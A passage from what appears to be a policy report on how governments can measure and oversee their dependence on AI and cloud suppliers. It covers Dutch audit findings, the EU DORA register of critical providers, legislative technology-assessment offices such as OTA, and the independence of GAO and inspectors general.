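The Netherlands Court of Audit came closer to measuring dependence in *Dark clouds are looming*, which it presented to parliament in January 2025. It asked every ministry for an overview of its cloud services, interviewed staff and outside experts, and examined three major contracts. The ministries reported 1,588 services but could not say whether 26% of them, roughly 410, were public, private or mixed. The Court considers this distinction fundamental. In a public cloud many customers share a provider's machines, while a private cloud serves one customer.

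The auditors then looked at the 126 public cloud services that mattered most to the ministries' work, more than half of which came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Ministries had to assess the risks of such services before using them, but had not done so for 84 of the 126. The true number of services may be higher than 1,588, since the auditors relied on the ministries' own lists.

Even if the ministries had made all 126 assessments, they could still have missed the risk to the government as a whole. For example, ten ministries might each correctly estimate a 2% chance per year of losing their cloud service for a week. If they use ten unrelated suppliers, the chance that all ten lose service in the same year is effectively zero. If they all use one supplier and its failures hit every customer, the chance is 2%. Each ministry's estimate would be the same in both cases, so someone has to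 compare the assessments to find the shared risk.

The Dutch Court of Audit recommended that the government deal with the large cloud companies as a single customer. The state secretary for digitalisation accepted the court's main conclusion and agreed that his own supervision had to improve. But the Dutch tax authority later went ahead with a move to Microsoft.

### Suppliers inside other suppliers' products

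A ministry that knows all its contracts may still not know whose AI model it is using. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) traces Anthropic's model Claude through products the American government already relies on. The data analysis company Palantir has built Claude into its platforms, Microsoft has built it into its Copilot assistant, and Amazon offers it through Bedrock, a service that rents out AI models. A list of contracts for these products would show those three companies as suppliers, but not Anthropic.

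This became a practical problem when the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let its model, Claude, be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The designation would have barred Pentagon contractors from doing business with Anthropic, so they would have needed to know where Claude was in their own products and in those they bought. The government announced a six-month phase-out for federal agencies and later softened its position. Goodwin and Salem, who want Congress to restrict military uses of AI and strengthen the civil service, conclude that the government would have been badly placed to respond to a real threat from the company.

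The three products probably involve different degrees of dependence. Bedrock offers models from several companies, so an agency that uses it may be able to switch models with modest changes to its software. An agency that uses Claude inside a finished product must usually wait for the vendor to switch. Goodwin and Salem point out that nobody can reliably identify code written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after the fact. That would matter a great deal to a government trying to remove all code from a supplier it distrusted. But reliance on Claude Code is a weaker kind of dependence, because finished code would keep running if Anthropic closed. The dependence becomes stronger if the agency no longer employs anyone who could maintain the code without AI.

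A list of contracts may understate how concentrated a government's AI supply is, and the HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares, can show by how much. Suppose ten resellers each provide 10% of a government's AI services. The index is 10 × 10² = 1,000, well below the 1,800 above which the American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated. Suppose also that eight of the resellers run on one company's model and two on another's. For the same purchases, the shares at the level of models are 80% and 20%, and the index is 80² + 20² = 6,800. If both models run in the same company's cloud, the index for clouds is 10,000.

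Gaps in the records make the result uncertain. Suppose the procurement office knows that five resellers use the first model and two use the second, but doesn't know which models the other three use. The index for models is 6,800 if all three use the first model, 5,000 if all three use the second, and 3,200 if each uses a model that no other reseller uses. So the office can be sure that 1,000 is far too low, even though it lacks data on 30% of the market. But it could easily miss a rise from 4,000 to 6,000, because both values fall within the range of uncertainty.

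### What the companies disclose

An investigator who can't get the answer from buyers might look for it on the suppliers' side. Private companies publish little about their business, so outsiders rely on estimates and leaks, which can be very inaccurate. In September 2026 many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that someone had raised the figure to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

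Both ways of counting can be legitimate. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and passes $30 on to the developer, the developer could report $100 of sales or $30. But anyone who compares one company's full count with another's partial count will misjudge their relative size. The disputed $20 billion also comes from customers who reach OpenAI's models through another company, and this indirect dependence is the hardest to see.

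Outsiders have misjudged the companies' use of computing too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI models. A regulator who relied on outside estimates might think the law covered models that fell below that threshold. In both cases the public figures made the company look bigger than it was, and outsiders needed information from inside the industry to find the mistake.

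Stock-market filings are more reliable, because a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits and penalties. They also show who controls the company. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and Fortune reported that a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, would carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board. A government that relies on Anthropic can therefore learn who would decide whether to change the terms of service.

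Company filings are written for investors, who want to know how far the company depends on its customers. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, and they count the whole federal government as one customer. A company with revenue of $50 billion would not have to disclose a customer that spent less than $5 billion a year, so a small country could run its entire benefits system on that company's models without appearing in its accounts.

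### The register that EU financial supervisors use

European finance has the nearest thing to a working dependency register. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets collect the registers and look for providers that the whole sector relies on.

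ESMA, the securities authority, sets out the process in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). After collecting the registers, the authorities work with national supervisors to assess how important each provider is to the financial system, whether it supports critical functions, and how easily its customers could replace it. They notify the providers they consider critical, allow them to object in writing, and then make the final decision. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies. These include Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and the French telecoms company Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

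This arrangement fixes several faults in public-sector records. Firms have a legal duty to keep the registers, and named authorities must read them. Supervisors can combine the registers to see when hundreds of banks share a supplier, which no single bank could know. They also consider whether customers could replace the provider, so they assess dependence as well as market share. For services that support critical functions, firms also list important subcontractors on the EU's standard form, which can reveal suppliers hidden behind other products.

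OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers* explains that providers can apply for designation themselves. Supervision may appeal to a company that wants banks to trust it.

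Banks have adopted AI faster than supervisors have extended the list. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, the European Central Bank's president, said AI's growth was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions. Supervision covers more of this AI than the list suggests, because Google develops its own models, and banks that rent other companies' models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft use clouds that supervisors already oversee. But a supervisor inspecting a cloud company may learn little about how a separate developer tests a new model or decides to withdraw an old one.

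The overseers can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, and the law allows fines in some circumstances. PayTechLaw counts about 30 supervisors for the 19 companies. Some of the listed companies are EU subsidiaries of foreign groups, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

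The first annual report under DORA found that outside providers caused a third of the financial sector's technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Supervisors now have a baseline for later years. DORA aims to keep financial services running, which isn't quite the same as reducing banks' dependence on their suppliers. It is too early to tell whether the law has made any bank less dependent. A cloud company could pass every inspection while its customers became steadily less able to leave, and good results might even encourage them to rely on it more.

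### Measuring power directly

A register of contracts can't capture a supplier's influence over laws, research or public opinion. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index that would. It treats power as a relationship between two actors and, following the political scientist Robert Dahl, breaks each relationship into several dimensions.

For example, a cloud company might want a ministry to approve a merger. The company's bases of power are its resources, such as money and data centres. Its means are the ways it can use them, such as offering discounts or lobbying. The scope of its power is the set of ministry decisions it can affect, including the merger decision. The degree is how much it changes the probability of a decision. If the ministry would have had a 30% chance of approving the merger on its merits, but has a 50% chance because it relies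 on the company, the degree is 20 percentage points.

The remaining dimensions are the costs to each side. Kim and colleagues describe the weaker side's cost as the cost of complying in their text, but as the cost of refusing in their diagram. The cost of refusing is more useful for studying dependence because, if the company might respond by withdrawing its service, this cost rises with lock-in.

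The index has no data yet. Kim and colleagues have worked out the concepts, which is the first of ten steps in an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) handbook on building indices. They recommend choosing the indicators by the Delphi method. Experts from technology companies, universities, governments and civil society would answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, repeating this until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity should make it harder for prominent experts to dominate the others.

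The index could reveal kinds of influence that no contract records, such as a company's funding of the academics who study it. But the degree of power will be very hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a ministry would have done if it had not relied on a company. Also, if the index treated the technology sector as a single actor, power could pass from fifty companies to three without changing the result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the sector contains very different companies and suggest that the final index could divide it.

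They are also wary of reducing power to one number, because the dimensions of power may not be comparable. That caution is sensible, but it makes the index less suitable as a trigger for an inquiry. Two auditors could disagree for years about how much power a supplier has over a ministry, but they could find out how long it takes to move a service to another supplier by moving one.

### A dependency register for public services

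A government could adapt the financial sector's approach to its own services. For each essential service, the responsible agency would record the company that holds the contract, the model inside the product and the cloud it runs on. It would also record how long a replacement would take and when staff last tested that estimate. A central office could then calculate each supplier's share at each layer and count the services that would fail at once if one supplier failed.

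This would probably be manageable, judging by the Dutch figures. The ministries reported 1,588 cloud services, but the auditors identified only 126 as important public cloud services, and a register could start with those. Checking the register need not take much work either. If 10% of the entries were wrong, auditors who examined 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. They would need a larger sample to estimate the error rate well, but an agency that expected such checks would have a reason to fill in the form carefully.

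Agencies can't supply all of this information themselves. A ministry that buys a finished product may be unable to find out which model is inside it, and the vendor may change the model from month to month. Contracts would have to require vendors to name the models and cloud services they use and to report any change. Some vendors would object that this reveals trade secrets. The objection has some merit for a small company whose main asset is a clever combination of other companies' models, but the government could keep the names confidential and publish only the totals.

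The replacement time would be the least reliable entry. An agency that has never tried to switch suppliers has little basis for an estimate, and it may give a short one to avoid attention. A register could therefore treat untested estimates as unknown. That might leave most of the column blank at first, but the central office could use the blanks to decide which services to test first.

A more serious security objection is that a complete list of essential services and the systems behind them would show an attacker which supplier to target to do the most damage. The government could restrict the full register to a few officials and auditors, and give parliament only the totals and the trend. It would then have to trust those few people to raise the alarm, because nobody outside could check the entries. Publishing everything would let outsiders check them but increase the risk of attack. As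 a compromise, the government could publish the details of less sensitive services, such as library catalogues and parking permits, so that researchers could look for errors that probably also affect the secret entries.

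## Technical expertise in legislatures

A dependency register would help a legislature only if somebody there could interpret it. Suppose a committee learns that 40 essential services run in one company's cloud. The company's representative testifies that agencies are free to leave because every contract allows termination on 90 days' notice. A member without technical help may accept that answer, but one with a staffer who has moved a large system would ask when an agency last tried to leave, how much software it had to rewrite, and whether the service kept running during the move. The member would then know which records to demand.

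Expertise also lets members write their own bills instead of relying on lobbyists' drafts. Kate Kohn's *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how lobbyists for AI companies are offering draft bills in Congress. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Those thresholds suit sudden disasters but would hardly ever apply to dependence that grows over ten years, and a member who adopted the draft might not notice the gap.

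Members of Congress can also draft bills more easily with a chatbot, but someone still has to know whether the text would work. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) relays a Politico report that error-ridden AI-written bills have overwhelmed the House lawyers who put members' proposals into legal form.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own office for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972. In the 1960s federal spending on research was climbing, and the committees that supervised it relied on expert witnesses from the agencies that would spend the money. Charles Mosher, a Republican congressman, thought the agencies' expertise left Congress "outmanned and outgunned". He and a Democratic colleague, Emilio Daddario, spent years building support for an independent source of advice.

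A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from a committee chair. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, decided whether to approve it. OTA's staff then recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, did the research with contractors, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The final report set out options and their likely consequences but recommended none of them, so members of either party could use it. A full study often took a year or two.

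The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) needed most of a decade to win trust, according to Erica Goldman in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stopped taking part in choosing staff and advisers. John Gibbons, the director from 1979, worked to keep the office out of party disputes. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused.

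Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). It had 143 full-time staff and a budget of about $22 million when a new Republican majority in Congress defunded it in 1995. Critics complained that its reports arrived too late for votes, that some were biased, and above all that other organisations could do the same work. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could restart the office by funding it and appointing a new board.

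Goldman, who supports reviving OTA, blames its closure on a lack of demand, because too few members used it. The office's design made low use likely, since most requests came from committee chairs. The great majority of the 535 members had never commissioned a study, so they didn't lose anything they had asked for when OTA closed. A new office could also close for lack of demand, even if its work were excellent.

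### What Congress has instead

Congress turned to two existing bodies, GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS). GAO, Congress's auditor, began making technology assessments in 2002 and completed 16 by 2019, fewer than one a year. OTA had averaged more than 30 documents a year, though many of those were short. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology office with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. CRS answers members' questions and writes briefings, mostly from existing research.

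A 2019 review for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration found gaps in what the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) offered. Takano (2024), a Democratic congressman from California, told a House subcommittee that the gaps were in help with finding experts, informal consultation, short- and medium-term reports, and horizon scanning, which means looking systematically for developments that will matter in a few years. The lack of horizon scanning is the most serious gap for noticing a slow trend, because members have to suspect a problem before they ask CRS about it. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small advisory office. Takano testified that Congress had given the two agencies more money but had not created the office.

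Even Congress's existing technical capacity is insecure. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), according to *OTA*, a page by CSRL, which campaigns to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress later kept GAO's funding roughly level.

Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Two representatives and two senators, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill in 2019 (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2019). The House voted $6 million for the office the same year, but the final budget left the money out. A 2022 version of the bill died in committee (LegiScan, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, 2022), and sponsors tried again in 2023. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats backed another request for $6 million (Capitol Hill Citizen,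 2025).

The latest bill appeared in the last week of October 2026, with about two months left to pass it. Four Democrats and one Republican are sponsoring it (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). The new Congressional Office of Technology would have to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint about OTA's slowness. It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, research groups and industry for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding. If Congress provided the $6 million that members have requested before, the office would have about an eighth of OTA's final budget, adjusted for inflation.

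Two more modest proposals needed sponsors in July 2026. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's technology office permanent. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the advisory office the academy recommended. That office would direct members' questions to the right experts and research the questions that nobody else covers.

### Britain and Germany

Several European parliaments set up similar offices and kept them after Congress closed OTA. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, has between ten and twenty staff, along with doctoral students who join for three months at a time. It mainly produces briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review and which make no recommendations. POST has published more than 700, roughly 20 a year.

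The German Bundestag's technology assessment office, known as TAB, dates from 1990 and has about a dozen researchers. The Bundestag contracts the work out to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and members from all the parliamentary groups choose the subjects together. Full studies often take more than a year, but TAB can also work quickly. It published a paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after the chatbot's release.

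These offices can explain a technology and the arguments about it, but a dozen people could not check how easily the Dutch government could replace its 1,588 cloud services. They would need an audit office to collect the facts. The survival of these offices is also weak evidence of their influence, because politicians have little reason to close an office that costs little and recommends nothing, even if they seldom act on what they read.

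Congress has far more staff than the British Parliament. A member of the House of Representatives can employ up to 18 permanent staff, and in 2024 had an allowance of around $1.9 million for staff, travel and office costs. A British MP outside London had about £251,000 for staff in 2024–25, enough for perhaps five people. Congressional committees together employ more than 2,000 people, although the House cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995. A select committee in the House of Commons usually has fewer than ten staff.

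Congress struggles to keep its staff. Many leave within about three years, and committee aides to the majority party often lose their jobs when control of the chamber changes. The House introduced a minimum salary of $45,000 only in 2022, and in 2023 it paid senior aides at most $212,100, much less than a leading AI company pays an experienced engineer. House of Commons committee clerks are permanent officials who serve every party, so committees lose less knowledge after an election. Neither legislature publishes a regular count of staff with technical training. Congress gets some of its technologists through outside fellowship programmes such as TechCongress.

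### When legislators borrow their bills

American states provide some of the best evidence that a shortage of expertise gives companies influence. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies together with state legislators, most of them Republicans, to write model bills. It also does research for the legislators, and said in the early 1990s that it handled 100 to 200 requests a month, often within hours. One Oregon legislator who valued this help had two staff members, his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide, who worked three days a week when the legislature was not in session.

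Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, used a leaked internal scorecard to identify which states enacted ALEC's bills in 1995. The 49 states in the data enacted 231 bills in total. Hertel-Fernandez compared each state's total with a survey of how legislators spent their time and with an index of legislative salaries, resources and session length.

The median state enacted three American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) bills. After adjusting for other factors, the model predicted about 14 ALEC bills in states where legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy and about two where they spent the largest. Legislatures one standard deviation higher on the index enacted nearly two fewer ALEC bills.

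A second analysis covered 1,236 legislators in ten states. Committee leaders, who usually have more staff and expertise, borrowed less from ALEC's model bills. Those models accounted for a predicted 17% of the bills sponsored by legislators with no leadership post, compared with 7% for those with three or more. Ideology made a bigger difference, with the predicted share 22 percentage points higher for the most conservative legislator than for the most liberal.

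Hertel-Fernandez argues that limited resources matter most for legislators who already favour business. For the most conservative legislator, the predicted share falls from 35% with no leadership posts to 10% with three or more, but for the most liberal the effect is unclear. This combined effect of ideology and resources is less certain than their separate effects, because the terms that test it directly are not statistically significant in either analysis.

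The study can't prove that better staffing would have kept ALEC's bills out. It compares states in a single year, so something else, such as political culture, might explain both small staffs and ALEC's success. The political scientist Lynda Powell has argued that interest groups have more influence in well-resourced legislatures, because seats there are worth more and campaigns cost more. The study and Powell could both be right, since a company that can't supply the text of a bill may still be able to pay for a campaign.

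Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* analyzes nearly 1,000 leaked proposals and estimates that state legislators derived 10,370 bills from them between 1995 and 2013, and enacted 1,573 of those bills.

The same thing could easily happen with AI, a technical subject on which companies already offer draft legislation. American state legislatures are the closest match, since many have part-time members and are writing AI laws. Congress has more staff, so the effect there may be smaller. A more serious limit is that these studies count bills, and an AI supplier that benefits from current practice may not need a new law. If a legislature never considers a dependency register because it lacks the expertise to think of one, a count of bills will not show the omission.

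### When legislators restrain a president

Political scientists have also studied whether a better-equipped legislature restrains the executive. Bolton and Thrower (2016), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, counted the executive orders (instructions to federal agencies) that American presidents issued between 1905 and 2013. They reason that a Congress with few staff must write vague laws, which leave an opposing president plenty of room to act alone. With more staff, it can write detailed laws and check how agencies carry them out. Before 1946, only two committees had staff who counted as expert, and Congress often borrowed specialists from the agencies it was supposed to oversee.

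From 1905 to 1944, presidents issued 55% more executive orders when the other party controlled at least one chamber of Congress, but from 1945 to 2013 they issued 10% fewer in that situation. Bolton and Thrower tested whether the size of committee staff could explain the reversal. They estimate that divided government raises the number of orders by about 36% when committees have 300 staff, roughly the number in 1914, and lowers it by about 21% when they have 3,000. The effect changes direction at around 1,100 staff.

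These figures are less precise than they look. The earlier period had only six years of divided government, although the result holds when Bolton and Thrower use the ideological distance between president and Congress instead of divided government. They had staff counts for only three years before 1947 (1914, 1930 and 1935) and estimated the rest. The 10% fall is no longer statistically significant if they divide the data at 1946 or 1947. The effect of staff is also hard to isolate because other changes came at about the same time, including laws that made the government publish executive orders and consult the public on new rules.

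Evidence from the states provides some support. Barber and colleagues (2019) examined 24,232 orders by governors between 1993 and 2013 and found that governors who faced an opposing legislature were more likely to act alone when it had little ability to retaliate.

The comparison with presidents works best for agencies, since they award the contracts to AI suppliers. If Congress passes a vague law on buying AI, each agency decides for itself how dependent to become, and its supplier can influence the decision. A detailed law could require agencies to have plans for leaving a supplier, and to test them. But dependence is harder for Congress to track than executive orders, which the government publishes. The facts about dependence are scattered across thousands of contracts, so more congressional staff would achieve less without better records.

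The theory also predicts that Congress will restrain presidents only when it opposes what they want. Bolton and Thrower conclude that limiting executive power takes a legislature with "not only the will but also the ability to do so".

### Knowledge or will

People who want more expertise in Congress believe its problem is a lack of ability. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues that members have very few trustworthy sources of information on technology and are surrounded by the industry's lobbyists. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has said that "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress". Representative Mark Takano points to the Senate's 2018 hearings with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, where senators seemed unprepared to ask relevant questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill’s Tech Squad Proposed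 by Bipartisan Group*.

Many members also have little direct experience of AI. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate staff can use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate on regulation. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) quotes critics who think politicians can't grasp how fast AI is changing unless they use it.

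AI could make technical knowledge easier for legislatures to obtain. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues that agencies need technical sophistication to govern well, but become harder for Congress and the courts to understand as they acquire it. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), he suggests that overseers could use AI to query large records and identify the assumptions behind an agency's decision. A committee might then do in an afternoon what used to take its staff a month, but it would be relying on an AI supplier's product to examine AI suppliers.

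Sceptics reply that Congress could have paid for more expertise long ago. For years it has declined to spend $6 million, or about $11,000 per member. Members may even prefer not to know, because if an expert office warned that a large employer in a member's district had too much power over public services, the member would have to offend the employer or explain why the warning didn't matter. Expert advice can also fail to stop a popular project. Congress kept funding missile defence after OTA published the paper that the Pentagon had wanted it to withdraw.

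None of this is decisive, because members who have never worked with an expert office may underestimate its value, and Congress could have good reasons to fund missile defence despite technical doubts. Some evidence also suggests that legislators act against their own views because they know too little. Patrick Hope, a Democrat in Virginia's legislature, told an audience in 2013 that fellow progressives had introduced ALEC bills after hearing only one side. In the ten states Hertel-Fernandez studied, about 36% of legislators who were not Republicans sponsored at least one such bill, though some of them probably agreed with it.

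A fellowship programme that places technologists in congressional offices could test whether members mainly lack the knowledge to challenge AI suppliers or the will to do so. If more offices wanted a technologist than the programme could supply, it could choose among them at random. Researchers would assess beforehand how willing each member was to challenge suppliers, then track the number of records the office requested, the member's follow-up questions at hearings and the member's votes on bills that suppliers opposed. If the main problem is a lack of knowledge, technologists should make a difference even in offices that had shown little interest in challenging suppliers. If it is a lack of will, they should mainly affect offices that were already worried, or improve members' questions without changing their votes.

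A study would have to report results separately for members who are willing to challenge suppliers and members who are not. Suppose 40% of members are willing, and a technologist raises the share of them who demand records from 10% to 50% but has no effect on anyone else. The average effect across all offices would be 16 percentage points. That average alone would not show whether technologists had a large effect on some members or a modest effect on all of them.

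A scandal would help show whether Congress had failed to act because it lacked knowledge or because it lacked the will, since a scandal can within days make members much more willing to act but leaves them knowing little more about the technology. If Congress responded to a week-long failure of benefit payments with rules that agencies could apply, that would suggest it had known enough all along. If it copied a supplier's draft, or set a deadline for leaving the supplier that no agency could meet, it probably lacked knowledge as well as will.

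## Independent oversight bodies and the limits of their powers

Expert staff can help a legislature ask better questions, but they rarely have the time or the legal right to obtain answers from departments and companies. Getting those answers is the job of oversight bodies, which governments usually describe as independent. How independent a body is depends on who appoints and removes its head, who sets its budget, what information it can compel, whether it can publish without permission, and whether anyone must respond to its findings.

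An oversight body's job security, access to information and freedom to publish each need to be checked separately. An auditor appointed for life can't report on contracts they have no right to see, and even if they can see every contract, the public may never see the findings if a minister has to approve publication.

| Body | Who appoints and removes the head | Who sets the budget | What it can compel | Can it publish freely? | Who must respond? |
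|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO (US audit office) | President and Senate appoint, only Congress removes | Congress | Agency records, some contractors' records | Yes, except secret material | Agencies, in writing within 180 days |
| Inspector general of a US department | President and Senate appoint, president removes | Congress | Department records, company documents | Mostly, but some department heads can block security work | The department, within six months |
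| Federal Trade Commission (US) | President and Senate appoint, president removes | Congress | Company documents and answers | Yes, except trade secrets | Nobody for a study, companies for an order |
| US and UK AI institutes | The ministry they belong to | Legislature and ministry | Nothing, since companies cooperate voluntarily | Only as far as the ministry allows | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Company documents, access to models | The Commission decides | Companies, which risk fines |

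### Audit offices

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has the best legal protection of the American oversight bodies. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. Only Congress can end the term early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for cause, according to *The changing of GAO's guard*, by the campaign group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. Under a 1980 law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates, and the president nominates one, according to GAO. The parties have sometimes failed to agree on candidates. In the 1990s they sent Bill Clinton separate lists, and he nominated David Walker, who was on both.

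This year Republican leaders skipped the commission (Krawzak, 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to head GAO. GAO has repeatedly found that the administration illegally withheld money Congress had approved, including $810 million in one September case (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). The budget director responded by calling GAO "hyper partisan".

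A Senate committee voted 8 to 7 on 1 December to approve Eric Ueland's nomination to lead the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the full Senate has yet to vote. Ueland told the committee that he would not be "a stooge" for the White House, and its chair, Rand Paul, says Democrats had months to submit names. But *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (Bracken, 2026) quotes a letter in which 540 former GAO employees told the committee's leaders that if one party regards GAO's head as partisan, that party will find it easy to dismiss even strong evidence. Some Republicans also have doubts. According to *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026), Senator Thom Tillis has kept the nomination out of a group vote, so senators would have to consider it separately.

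An auditor's long term in office is meant to protect them from an angry president, but it protects whoever gets the job, so the choice of auditor matters more. If the Senate confirms Ueland, the next three presidents could find a partisan auditor as hard to replace as this president would find an independent one.

GAO's funding is less secure than its head's tenure. Congress gave it $812 million for fiscal 2026, enough to support about 3,350 full-time staff when combined with other income. The House Appropriations Committee then voted 34–28 for a 2027 bill that would cut this to $611.9 million and bar GAO from suing over withheld funds, Roll Call reported. The Project On Government Oversight, another campaign group, estimated in *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* that the cut would eliminate 1,000 jobs. By November, a new version of the bill instead proposed an increase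 of nearly 6% (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*).

An audit office can lose staff without Congress voting for a cut. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), the acting comptroller general asked for a 5.9% budget increase for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). He explained that GAO would still have 10% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024, because its budgets have been flat while pay and health insurance have become more expensive.

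Congress also decides most of what GAO studies, because congressional requests and legal mandates take up at least 95% of GAO's resources. That leaves the equivalent of about 170 people for everything else. GAO will probably examine the government's dependence on AI suppliers as a whole only if a committee asks. The request could come from the opposition, since GAO also works for the senior minority members of committees.

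GAO's findings have little force unless somebody acts on them. Agencies must reply to its recommendations but can reject them. GAO can sue over withheld funds, and a Supreme Court ruling last year suggested that nobody else may have standing to do so, according to *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026). But GAO has not sued this administration, and POGO counts only one such lawsuit since the law passed in 1974. Paul says Congress let waste grow by ignoring GAO's recommendations.

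Other countries give the executive a smaller role in choosing the state auditor. The Dutch parliament draws up the list from which the government appoints members of the Court of Audit, who serve until retirement. In Britain, the prime minister can propose a new auditor general only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who is by convention an opposition MP. A commission made up mostly of MPs examines the audit office's budget. The R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* argues that the American president should have no role in choosing an auditor who works for Congress and examines the president's own branch.

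### Inspectors general

More than 70 American federal agencies have an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct from inside the agency. Before recent cuts these offices employed about 14,000 people, several times as many as GAO. An inspector general can read contracts and emails that an outside auditor may not know exist, and can subpoena documents from contractors. Few people are better placed to find out, for example, whether a department could really leave its AI supplier.

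Inspectors general are also much easier to dismiss. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but doesn't need anybody's consent. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without notice, including the one at the Defense Department (Shane (2025), in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*). The department signed large agreements with AI companies later that year. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because the president could then have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

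Close to 20 inspectors general had been dismissed by June 2026 (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024, and inspectors general are publishing fewer reports (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*), though not necessarily worse ones. Katz and Alms (2026, *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*) also found cancelled reports and deleted web pages. At the Education Department, an acting inspector general appears to have lost the post over a report on how layoffs had affected work that Congress requires (Newhouse, 2026, *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports*).

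Each inspector general covers one agency, so none counts how many agencies rely on the same AI supplier. Their joint council could do this, but the administration put its funding on hold in 2025. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* that a House bill would abolish the council. The bill's supporters have a real complaint, because GAO found that the council often missed legal requirements when investigating inspectors general accused of misconduct. If the bill passed, another body would need to compare findings across departments.

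### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

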